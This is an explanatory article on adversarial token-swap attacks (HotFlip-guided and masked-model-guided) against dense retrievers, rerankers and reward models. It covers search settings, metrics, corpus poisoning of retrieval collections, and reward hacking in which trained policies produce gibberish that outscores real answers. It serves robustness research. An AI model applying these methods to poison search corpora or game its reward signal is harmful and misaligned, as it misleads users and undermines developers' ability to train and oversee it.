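# Word and token swap attacks on ranking models: HotFlip-guided and masked-language-model-guided search

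## Models that score text, and what counts as a successful attack

Many AI systems depend on a scorer, a model that takes in a text and returns a single number. Search engines use these scores to order passages, and developers use them to tell a chatbot's better answers from its worse ones. A swap attack takes a text that should rank low and replaces words or tokens in it, one step at a time, until it ranks high.

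Researchers have mostly studied attacks on search models separately from attacks on chatbot training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats them as one problem and runs the same attacks on three kinds of scorer: dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "tree" is usually one token, while a rare name may split into several. For every token in its vocabulary the model stores a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the token's embedding. The layers of the model turn the sequence of embeddings into an output, and in a scorer that output is one score. (The word "embedding" also has a second use, for a single vector that stands for a whole text.)

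Anyone who has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, can also compute the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding. For each entry of the embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would rise if that entry grew slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust parameters during training, but an attacker can leave the parameters alone and use gradients to look for changes to the text. The gradient can suggest a direction in which to move an embedding, but it does not by itself give a valid edit, because text changes only in whole tokens and an attacker can't move "tree" one percent of the way towards "coffee".

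### The three scorers

Tamber and colleagues illustrate their attacks with the query "is caffeine an narcotic" and a passage of about a hundred words on the benefits of trees. A search system should rank that passage near the bottom.

A dense retriever turns the query into one vector $u$ and the passage into another vector $v$, separately, and compares the two. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

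$$s(q,x)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Some retrievers use the inner product $u\cdot v$ without the division. A passage that explains how caffeine acts on the body should get a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as the query's, and the trees passage should not. The passage vectors do not depend on the query, so the operator can compute them in advance and search millions of them quickly. In the *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) models, these vectors have 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 entries, depending on model size.

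A reranker processes query and passage together. For each pair it returns a relevance score, and the system sorts a short list by those scores. The rerankers here are pointwise, meaning that they score each passage without seeing its competitors. Given the caffeine query and the trees passage in one input, a reranker can relate individual words of one to individual words of the other, which a retriever with two separate vectors cannot do. The price is a full run of the model for every pair. Search systems therefore chain the two: a retriever picks a small set of candidates from the whole collection and a reranker puts them in order. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of attacks and defences in search, write both designs as one formula,

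$$f(q,d)=g\big(\psi(q),\,\phi(d),\,\eta(q,d)\big),$$

where $\psi$ and $\phi$ extract features from the query and the document, $\eta$ extracts features from the pair, and $g$ turns them into a score. In a dense retriever $\eta$ is usually absent.

A reward model scores an AI system's response to a prompt. One test prompt from Tamber and colleagues is a request for a step-by-step guide to building a racial slur generator. It is paired with two responses, a refusal that offers help with something else and an eight-step guide, and the reward model should score the refusal higher. Developers use such scores to pick the best of several sampled answers, or to train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model so that its responses score higher.

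All three scorers learn from comparisons. For a reward model, with a chosen response $x^+$ and a rejected response $x^-$ to the same prompt, training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,x^+)}}{e^{s(q,x^+)}+e^{s(q,x^-)}}.$$

The search models in the study use the same kind of loss, with one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. The scorer is meant to order texts, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

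### The attacker's problem

Let $q$ be a query or prompt, $x$ a text that should rank low, and $A$ the text or texts that should stay above it. The attacker looks for an edited text $x'$ such that

$$s(q,x')>\max_{y\in A}s(q,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x'\text{ is close to }x.$$

The second condition keeps the attacker from replacing $x$ with a good answer to the query. Published attacks define it differently. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an early word-substitution attack on search models, requires the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ to stay above a threshold, and measures it with a separate model that turns each text into a vector. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) describes an attacker who may replace at most $\epsilon M$ words in a document of $M$ words, each with a synonym. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes similarity in the objective,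 so the attacker can trade some of it for a better position.

Tamber and colleagues set a looser bound, under which "close" means little more than "reachable from $x$ by small edits". Their search can take up to 512 steps, each adding one edit, and has no similarity threshold or synonym list. Since 512 is about five times the number of words in the trees passage, the search could replace every word in it.

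### When an attack counts as a success

A ranking flip is the event that $x'$ passes everything in $A$. What $A$ contains depends on the scorer.

| Scorer | Text under attack | What the edited text must beat |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | A passage that human assessors rated irrelevant | Every other passage in a collection of 8.8 million |
| Reranker | A passage that human assessors rated irrelevant | Every other candidate, in a list built from the retriever's top 100 |
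| Reward model | A rejected response | The chosen response to the same prompt |

For the two search models, Tamber and colleagues took queries from two public test collections in which assessors had graded passages from 0 to 3, and attacked three grade-0 passages per query. For reward models, they used 100 prompts from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, and attacked all three rejected responses. They first removed every prompt on which any evaluated model already preferred a rejected response, so each attack on a reward model starts from a correct ranking and any flip is an error caused by the edits.

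In one example of a flip, a dense retriever ranked the trees passage first for the caffeine query after forty token swaps, all in the second half of the passage.

Requiring a passage to rank first is a demanding criterion. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the document rises at all, so moving a page from 60th to 59th place counts as a success. In other work on search, the document must enter the top 10 or top 20. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same criterion. Even within the table above, the reward-model attack has to beat only one competing text, while the retriever attack has to beat millions.

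Tamber and colleagues call failures of this kind "directly testable", and contrast them with failures of models that write free text. An attacker wants a chatbot to produce something it should not, but the range of undesirable outputs has no clear limit. A researcher can check whether the chatbot produced a particular target sentence, but assessing other outputs requires a definition of harm and a judge to apply it, and both are open to dispute. To test a scorer, the researcher compares two scores and checks whether they are in the wrong order, which requires no definition of harm.

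Attacks on models that score text differ from attacks on chatbots more in how success is tested than in method. The same paper acknowledges that attacks on chatbots can also maximise a score, such as the probability the model assigns to a target response, but these attacks lack a general criterion for success.

The test is simple because it assumes that the grades human assessors gave the original text $x$ also apply to the edited text $x'$. An irrelevant passage must still be irrelevant to the query after the edits, and the worse of two responses must still be the worse one. The test doesn't check this, since it uses only the score of $x'$. If the edits had turned the trees passage into a fair answer about caffeine, first place would be the right result, but the test would still record a failure of the scorer.

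### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the scorer's parameters and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit texts and observe outputs. Papers on swap attacks generally use "white-box" whenever the attacker has the parameters, because computing gradients requires nothing more. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves the term for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and classes an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data as "gray-box".

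Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of black-box access. In the score-based setting, the attacker sees the score the model assigns to each text. In the decision-based setting, the attacker sees only the resulting ranking, as an ordinary search engine user does.

The two swap attacks that Tamber and colleagues compare need different levels of access to the scorer. HotFlip-guided swaps are proposed using the scorer's own gradients, which requires white-box access. MLM-guided swaps are proposed by a masked language model, a separate model trained to fill in hidden words, and the attack needs only the scorer's output scores to decide which proposals to keep.

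Gradient attacks can still work when the model's parameters are hidden. Wu and colleagues sent queries to a search model, trained a substitute on the rankings it returned, and used the substitute's gradients to find edits that also worked on the original. Liu and colleagues describe this as the usual approach to black-box attacks in search, and note that ranked lists provide plenty of data for training the substitute. According to NIST, another reason to study white-box attacks is that they test a system against the worst case.

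### Who edits texts in practice

People have manipulated web pages to gain traffic for as long as search engines have existed. Google's spam policies include some crude forms of the attacks described here. One is keyword stuffing, which means repeating search terms until the text sounds unnatural. Another is copying someone else's page and changing it slightly, "for example, by substituting synonyms". In May 2026, Google clarified that these policies also cover AI-generated answers in its search results, according to a trade-press item, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

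The policy is evidence that spammers have a motive and use simple methods, but it does not establish that they run gradient-guided searches against live search engines. Liu and colleagues argue that subtler edits are a concern because stuffed keywords are easy to detect, which leaves a reason to look for changes that are harder to detect.

Search collections that feed chatbots are a second target. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves passages for a question and a language model writes its answer from them. *ProGRank* (2026) describes corpus poisoning as injecting or modifying passages so that particular queries retrieve them and the generated answer changes accordingly. An attacker needs no access to the language model, only a way to get a text into the collection. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests the threat with documents that contain 50 tokens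 optimised by HotFlip, often a jumble of scripts and languages. The attack tunes these documents on one set of queries and succeeds if at least one document reaches the top 20 for queries not used in the tuning. This is harder than moving a single passage for a single known query because the queries are unseen, but easier in that 20th place is enough.

A reward model can be attacked without anyone intending it. During RLHF, the language model in training, known as the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Like a swap attack, this procedure searches for texts with high $s(q,x')$, and if some bad texts score well, it will tend to find them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, defines reward hacking as optimisation towards responses with high predicted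 reward but without correspondingly high true utility. It attributes reward hacking to a shift in distribution. The reward model learned from one population of responses, and training moves the policy towards another, on which the reward model's accuracy is not guaranteed.

Unlike a swap attack, a policy writes whole responses instead of editing a fixed one, so it has no particular $x$ to stay close to. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour, which serves a similar purpose to the closeness condition.

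Recent experiments show how far scores can diverge from quality. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that policies trained on process reward models, which score the steps of a piece of reasoning, reached near-perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built such an attack deliberately. They removed the drift penalty and used a fixed mapping to replace the tokens in the policy's output with other tokens, so the reward model received text with no linguistic meaning. The policy learned from the scores alone, which makes this a black-box attack.

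Their main target was a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave reference answers written by GPT-5 an average reward of 17.48. Gibberish from the trained policies averaged 33.64 under one mapping and 43.78 under another, and outscored the reference answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases respectively. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42 and never outscored a reference, so the reward model did not score nonsense highly in general, but the training had found particular nonsense that it did score highly.

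## The search loop that both attacks share

HotFlip-guided and MLM-guided swaps use the same search loop. At each step, a proposer generates edited versions of the current text, and the ranking model under attack scores each one. The search keeps the versions with the highest scores and continues from those. Tamber and colleagues use this loop for both kinds of swap and for rudimentary manipulations, which are random string edits such as deleting a letter or doubling a word.

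In pseudocode, with $q$, $x$ and $A$ as before:

```
threshold = highest score s(q, y) among the texts y in A
beam = [x]
for step = 1, 2, ..., T:
    candidates = []
    for each text z in beam:
        for each of the V variants z' returned by propose(z):
            compute s(q, z') and add z' to candidates
    if the best candidate scores above threshold:
        stop: ranking flip, step count = step
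    beam = the B highest-scoring texts among the candidates
           and up to K texts kept from earlier steps
stop: no flip within the budget
```

The attacks differ only in `propose`, which uses the scorer's gradients in one and a masked language model in the other. The threshold needs computing only once, because the texts in $A$ do not change during the attack. Each step therefore needs no more scorings to beat 8.8 million passages than to beat one response.

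*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library, splits attacks on language models into four parts: a goal that defines success, constraints on the allowed edits, a transformation that generates the edits, and a search method. Tamber and colleagues vary only the transformation, but the attacks as originally published also differ in their search methods and constraints. In the library's catalogue, the word-level version of HotFlip uses beam search, while two attacks that fill in masked words with the language model BERT rank the words of the text by importance and change them one after another. Comparing the published success rates would therefore mix the effect of the transformation with the effects of the search and the constraints.

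### One step by hand

This example uses two beams ($B=2$), three variants per beam ($V=3$), and one sentence of the trees passage: "Trees also support local climates by releasing moisture into the air." It assumes that the previous step kept two edited versions, with invented scores of 0.31 and 0.28, and that the passage needs a score above 0.80 to rank first for the caffeine query.

| Text in the beam | Proposed swap | New score |
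|---|---|---|
| "… local climates by releasing **coffee** into the air" (0.31) | air → brain | **0.36** |
| | climates → patients | 0.33 |
| | Trees → Plants | 0.30 |
| "… **sleepy** climates by releasing moisture into the air" (0.28) | climates → patients | **0.35** |
| | air → blood | 0.32 |
| | support → cool | 0.27 |

The search has now computed six scores. None exceeds 0.80, so it keeps the two best texts, at 0.36 and 0.35, and drops the rest, along with both older texts, which score lower. If every proposal had lowered the score, the older texts could have stayed in the beam, and the search would not have lost progress.

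A greedy search keeps only one text, so it would continue only from "coffee into the brain". Suppose the best next swap there gives 0.38, while changing "moisture" to "caffeine" in the "sleepy patients" text gives 0.43. The beam search finds the better text because it kept the runner-up. Several swaps can work well together even if the first was not the best single swap.

### Settings and cost

Tamber and colleagues set $B=16$, $V=16$ and $T=512$, and keep up to $K=8$ earlier candidates. The number of scorings therefore has a ceiling:

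$$16\times16=256\ \text{per step},\qquad 256\times512=131{,}072\ \text{per text}.$$

The true maximum is slightly lower because the first step starts from one text instead of sixteen. A search also stops as soon as it finds a flip. Attacking 300 rejected responses for a reward model takes at most about 39 million scorings. The HotFlip runs against the 3-billion-parameter reward models took the most compute of any part of the evaluation, roughly 24 hours per model on one H100 GPU.

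An exhaustive search would need far more scorings than this. A passage of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about three million single swaps, so trying all of them for each of 16 beams would take about 48 million scorings at every step.

The original method, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), was designed to avoid this expense. It attacked a news classifier mainly by changing single characters. Let $b$ be the beam width, $r$ the number of edits, $L$ the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet or vocabulary. Testing every possible change at every step takes $O(brL|V|)$ runs of the model. HotFlip needs $O(br)$ forward passes, which compute the output, and as many backward passes, which compute the gradients. One backward pass estimates the effect of every possible change at once, which removes the factor $L|V|$, about three million in the example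 above.

The original search differs from the later loop in how it ranks its candidates. It adds up estimated gains along the path. For changes $c_1,\dots,c_r$, with $J$ the classifier's loss (which the attacker wants to raise), $x_0$ the original text and $x_i$ the text after the first $i$ changes, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\partial J(x_{i-1})}{\partial c_i}.$$

The loop of Tamber and colleagues uses the gradient only to shortlist variants, then runs the scorer on each one to get its actual score. These extra runs are useful because the gradient can miss the best token. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared estimated with true effects in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* and found that the gradient picked the best token only 9% of the time.

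The gradients add fairly little compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual rule of thumb that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Computing one gradient per beam therefore adds the equivalent of about three forward passes to the sixteen needed to score the variants, or roughly a fifth. MLM-guided swaps need no backward pass, but they require running a second model, and the compute this takes depends on that model's size.

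Running time is a poor substitute for such counts because it depends heavily on the implementation. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) cut the time to generate one adversarial document from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

### How much the search method matters

Greedy search is beam search with a width of one, and it is often nearly as good. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in attacks on a BERT model that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using three rules for which replacement words are allowed. The rules draw on word vectors or on one of two lexical databases, WordNet and HowNet, and add checks on similarity and part of speech.

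| Allowed replacements | Greedy: success (mean queries) | Beam width 8: success (mean queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours among word vectors | 39.5% (810) | 42.7% (5,546) |
| WordNet | 63.2% (1,480) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| HowNet | 93.2% (3,668) | 95.6% (19,810) |

The wider beam raised the success rate by two to four percentage points but used five to seven times as many queries. Changing the allowed replacements raised the greedy search's success rate from 39.5% to 93.2%. Yoo and colleagues conclude that a new search method needs to be tested on the same set of allowed edits as the old one, since a higher success rate may otherwise only reflect looser limits on edits.

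Conversely, a comparison of proposers has to keep the search fixed, because the search itself can change the success rate. In retrieval, the common form of HotFlip picks one position at random, tries the most promising replacements for it and keeps the best swap if it helps. This search can pick the same unproductive position again. Su and colleagues instead spread the same number of candidates, 150, over all 30 positions of the passage, five for each, and moved on to the next five whenever none helped. Against one retriever, ANCE, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another, with gradients proposing the swaps in both versions.

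A shared loop removes this source of confusion but not the one that Yoo and colleagues describe. HotFlip can propose any token in the scorer's vocabulary, whereas a masked language model favours words that fit the context. The two attacks therefore search different sets of texts, and a difference between their results reflects both how well each proposer guides the search and which texts it can reach.

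### Success rate and step count

Two numbers summarise a batch of attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked texts for which the search reaches a ranking flip within its budget. The step count is the number of steps a search takes to reach the flip.

The number of changed words can be smaller than the number of steps, because a later swap can replace an earlier one. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, the MLM-guided search made 113 swaps in a stretch of 50 words. A text carried over from an earlier step also contains fewer edits than the number of steps so far.

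Failed attacks raise a problem for the average, because they have no step at which a flip occurred. Tamber and colleagues log them as 512 steps. The caption of their main results table, however, describes the figure as the average number of steps for a successful attack, which suggests that failures are left out. The two averages can be far apart. If $\bar t_{\text{succ}}$ is the mean over successful attacks and $\bar t_{\text{all}}$ the mean with every failure entered as 512, then

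$$\bar t_{\text{all}}=\text{ASR}\cdot\bar t_{\text{succ}}+(1-\text{ASR})\cdot512.$$

If the reported mean includes failures, solving for the other average gives the correction:

$$\bar t_{\text{succ}}=\frac{\bar t_{\text{all}}-(1-\text{ASR})\cdot512}{\text{ASR}}.$$

At an ASR of 100%, the two averages are the same. At low success rates, the correction is large. Rudimentary manipulations succeeded in 29.7% of attacks on one reward model, which Tamber and colleagues had trained heavily to resist them, and the reported mean is 408 steps. If that figure includes failures, the successful attacks took

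$$\frac{408-0.703\times512}{0.297}\approx162$$

steps on average.

This example also suggests which reading is right. If flips occurred at a steady rate throughout the search, the successful attacks would average a little under 256 steps, or fewer if some texts are easier than others and flip early. An average of 408 over successes alone would mean that flips became much more frequent towards the end of the budget, which is possible but odd. A mixture of easy and hard texts would produce an average like 162. The reported means therefore probably include failures, although the caption is not entirely clear on this.

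Both averages have drawbacks. The mean over successes leaves out the texts that the attack failed to flip, so a defence that makes hard texts unbreakable can lower this mean while making the model more robust. Counting failures as 512 avoids this problem, but it understates the effort needed to flip those texts by an unknown amount. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the whole budget for an unsuccessful trial when they measure attack effort.

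Including failures has another advantage. Let $F(t)$ be the share of texts that have flipped by step $t$. Then

$$\text{ASR}=F(512),\qquad \bar t_{\text{all}}=\sum_{t=0}^{511}\big(1-F(t)\big).$$

The ASR is the curve's final value, while the mean step count depends on the whole curve, so step counts can separate models whose success rates are all close to 100%. For example, HotFlip-guided swaps succeed in 100% of attacks on every dense retriever in the study, with or without defensive training, so any difference in robustness to them can appear only in the step counts.

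### How the budget changes the verdict

An experiment with two budgets shows why the search allows as many as 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues used rudimentary manipulations to attack two versions of a dense retriever. One had only ordinary training, and the other also had adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked texts, here texts with the same kind of random edits.

| Search | Most scorings per passage | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training |
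|---|---|---|---|
| 8 beams, 8 variants, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 beams, 16 variants, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training cuts the attack's success rate by 87% under the small search but by only 22% under the large one. Testing with the small search alone would therefore make it seem close to a solution. Of 291 passages, the small search flipped 27 in the adversarially trained retriever, and the large search flipped 227 in the same retriever.

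The training still slowed the attack considerably, despite the 78% success rate. Under the large search, the reported means are 62.7 steps for the ordinary retriever and 263 for the adversarially trained one. Among successful attacks alone, the means are about 61 and 193, so successful attacks on the trained retriever took roughly three times as many steps. The small search's limit of 128 steps falls between these averages, which helps explain why that search made the two retrievers look so different. But the experiment changed the number of beams, variants and steps together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also covers only random edits to passages for one type of scorer.

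Even a 512-step limit is arbitrary, and can make an attack that would succeed with more steps look like a failure. In another example from the same paper, the guide to building a slur generator outscored the refusal only after 4,295 rudimentary manipulations, all in the last part of the response.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions about budgets in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked text classifiers of many sizes and found that success rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, including against adversarially trained models. At every model size they studied, if a defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computation spent on the attack. To avoid saturation, they chose a different attack strength for each task that kept success rates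 away from 0% and 100%. Tamber and colleagues instead accept rates near 100% and compare the number of steps.

Several papers on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to do what its developers trained it to refuse, now report the budget as one of their results. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes Budget@τ, the predicted number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate τ. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that stronger models took many more attempts to break, so capping attempts protected them considerably but did little for weaker models, where most successes came early.

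Ehghaghi and colleagues also count arithmetic operations, because a step of one attack can require far more computation than a step of another. Three attacks on a small chatbot, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, all succeeded 99% of the time within ten steps. To reach a 50% success rate, however, the gradient-based attack needed 20 trillion operations per prompt, while the least computationally demanding attack, which wraps the request in ready-made templates, needed 8 trillion.

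## How HotFlip uses gradients to propose swaps

In the `propose` step of the search loop, HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would raise the score.

### The estimate

The derivation starts with a one-hot vector $x_i$ for the token at position $i$. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ adds a vector $w$ to $x_i$, where $w$ has −1 in entry $a$, +1 in entry $b$ and 0 everywhere else.

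The gradient gives the slope of the score in any direction, including the direction of $w$. Ebrahimi and colleagues use that slope to estimate the effect of the swap. Because $w$ has only two non-zero entries, only two partial derivatives remain:

$$\Delta s\approx\nabla_{x_i}s\cdot w=\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

HotFlip gives the formula for a classifier's loss, but it applies to any output with a gradient. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the slope at the current text stays the same from $a$ to $b$.

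A language model turns the one-hot vector into an embedding by looking up the token's stored vector. The lookup amounts to a weighted sum of all stored embeddings, $\sum_t x_i^{(t)}e_t$, in which the current token has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. By the chain rule, the partial derivative for token $b$ is $e_b\cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The estimate becomes

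$$\text{estimated gain}=(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot g_i.$$

It measures how far the swap moves the embedding in the direction that raises the score. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) used this form to search for short phrases that change a model's output when added to the start of any input. The paper also tried projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps on the embeddings themselves, and found that the linear estimate converged faster.

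One backward pass returns $g_i$ for every position in the text. The attacker then ranks the whole vocabulary at a position by taking the dot product of $g_i$ with each stored embedding. With 768-entry embeddings, this takes about 2.3 billion multiplications for the earlier example of a 100-token passage with three million possible swaps. A model the size of BERT, with 110 million parameters, needs more multiplications than that to score the passage once.

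Once the search has chosen a position, it can rank candidates by $e_{\text{new}}\cdot g_i$ alone, because $e_{\text{old}}\cdot g_i$ is the same for every candidate there. Comparing swaps at different positions requires the full formula, because the tokens being replaced differ. The attacker also needs the full formula to tell whether the estimated effect of a swap is a gain or a loss.

### A worked example

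To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose each embedding has two entries. The position holds the word "moisture" from the trees passage, with embedding $(0.1, 0.4)$, and the gradient at that position is $(0.8, -0.3)$.

| Candidate | Embedding | Change from old token | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| narcotic | (0.4, −0.6) | (0.3, −1.0) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
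| shade | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.3, −0.3) | −0.15 | −0.22 |

For "coffee", the estimate is $0.8\times0.8+(-0.2)\times(-0.3)=0.64+0.06=0.70$. Leaving out the old token lowers the estimates for all three candidates by 0.04, to 0.66, 0.50 and −0.19, so their order stays the same.

The last column assumes that the score flattens out along the first axis, so each true gain is smaller than its estimate by 0.75 times the square of the change in the first entry. Swapping in "coffee" changes that entry a lot and loses most of the estimated gain, while "narcotic" mainly changes the other entry and keeps nearly all of it. The gradient doesn't capture this difference because it describes only the slope at the starting point.

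An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose "coffee" and get less than half the available gain. An attacker who shortlisted both words and ran the scorer on each would find that "narcotic" is better, using two extra runs. The method can therefore work even when the gradient doesn't rank the best token first, as long as good tokens make the shortlist. Measurements by Su and colleagues suggest that they usually do. The gradient's first choice was rarely the best token, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time.

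### A character-level attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model that sorts news stories into four topics. The model reads text character by character, so a "flip" replaces one character. In one example, it labelled a story about the South African township of Soweto as World news with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in the phrase "mood of optimism" changed the label to Science and Technology with 95% confidence.

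The same formula covers inserted and deleted characters. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, and deleting one shifts it to the left, so either edit amounts to a flip at every later position. The estimate for the edit is the sum of the estimates for all $N$ flips. More flips make a longer vector, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide by the vector's length, $\sqrt{2N}$, to make the edits comparable. About 80% of the edits in the attack were plain flips.

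With a beam of ten texts and a limit of 10% of the characters changed, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required at least 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When the threshold was 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

A single letter can have such an effect because the classifier builds each word's vector from its characters, so a misspelling can produce a vector far from the intended word's. For example, after a flip changed "local" to "loral", the words with the closest vectors were "moral" and "coral".

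Most of these errors don't stop people from understanding the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort original and attacked stories by topic, and the workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. It helped that the attack allowed a flip only if the result was not a word the model knew. Swapping whole words, however, often changes what a text says, so Ebrahimi and colleagues added constraints on meaning when they applied their method to words. Later attacks on search models kept the gradient estimate but mostly dropped the constraints.

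### HotFlip on dense retrievers

The news attack edits one text to change one prediction. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, set themselves a broader task. They wanted a single passage that a dense retriever would return for many different queries, including queries the attacker had never seen. With $u_q$ for the vector of query $q$ and $v(p)$ for the vector of passage $p$, the attack looks for the passage with the highest average similarity to a set $Q$ of training queries:

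$$\max_{p}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}u_q\cdot v(p).$$

The search starts from a random passage in the collection, cut to 50 tokens, and runs for 5,000 steps. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the 50 positions at random.
2. Draw a batch of 64 queries and compute the gradient of their average similarity to the passage.
3. Shortlist the 100 tokens with the highest $e_{\text{new}}\cdot g_i$ for that position.
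4. Compute the actual similarity for each of the 100 and put in the best one.

Zhong and colleagues tested the result on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. They added one such passage to a collection of 2.7 million and attacked Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of queries and passages. The passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the test queries. Tamber and colleagues instead report success rates as shares of attacked texts.

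Retrievers trained on labelled pairs resisted a single passage much better, with attack success rates of 1% or less. To attack them, Zhong and colleagues sorted the training queries into clusters and tuned one passage to each cluster. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the test queries for every retriever they tried.

Contriever is weak partly because it compares vectors by their inner product, which equals $\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. A passage with a very long vector can therefore score highly for all queries within a wide range of angles, even though no passage vector can point towards every query at once. The search found such passages. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of the passage vectors, the success rate of 50 adversarial passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. The retriever that Tamber and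 colleagues attack uses the cosine, which ignores length, so its failures must come from the direction of the vector.

The tuned passages read as strings of unrelated words, but the words can reflect the topic of the target queries. The passage for a cluster of queries about basketball contained "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets". Part of a passage can also be readable text. In a further test, Zhong and colleagues put a false claim about government poisoning at the start of the passage, where a reader would see it first, and tuned only the tokens after it. One such passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of queries on Contriever, and with ten passages the figure rose to 59.6%.

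Passages tuned on one set of queries often worked on queries about other subjects. For example, fifty passages tuned on Natural Questions worked against Contriever on 94.1% of questions in a finance collection. But the success rate was below 0.5% when passages were transferred between Contriever and a close relative, and passages did not transfer at all between different families of retriever.

### What a reproduction found

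Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas reran these experiments in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. Their main change, which together with batch processing cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes, was to average the query vectors before the search. For the inner product,

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}u_q\cdot v(p)=\bar u\cdot v(p),\qquad \bar u=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}u_q.$$

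The attacker can therefore compute $\bar u$ once and use a single gradient, whereas the original code accumulated one for each query. This shortcut relies on the separate query vectors that a dense retriever produces, so it doesn't work on a reranker, which has none.

The faster version was about as effective overall, but its results varied more when it made only one passage. On Contriever it averaged 73.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points, compared with 80.1% and 2.7 points for the original code. Li and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the use of a single gradient. But by the equation above, the two gradients are identical for the same batch of queries, so the cause may be something else, such as how the two programs group the queries.

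Li and colleagues reproduced most of the original results when they ran the original code. The table gives the share of Natural Questions test queries for which an adversarial passage reached the top 20. "Contriever-ms" is Contriever after further training on web search data.

| Retriever | One passage: original | One passage: rerun | 50 passages: original | 50 passages: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
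| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on this dataset | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

A single passage fooled Contriever-ms on 48.4% of queries in the rerun, against 0.5% in the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error and had received no answer when they wrote. But the rerun was also higher for Contriever-ms in every other setting. With 50 passages on the web search collection MS MARCO, for instance, it reached 95.3%, against 34.9% in the original. A difference in settings or model version would fit this pattern better than a typing error. Su and colleagues measured 58.4% for HotFlip on the same retriever and queries, which also supports the higher figure. However, they searched a sample of only 10,000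 passages, where reaching the top 20 is easier.

The reproduction added two retrievers, TAS-B and Dragon+, and reports that HotFlip is less effective against more advanced and recent models. Vector length again seems to be part of the reason. In a test on a collection of arguments, adversarial passages for Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, about five times the 1.69 of normal passages. For Dragon+, the averages were 70.87 for adversarial passages and 65.65 for normal ones, so the attack gained little from length.

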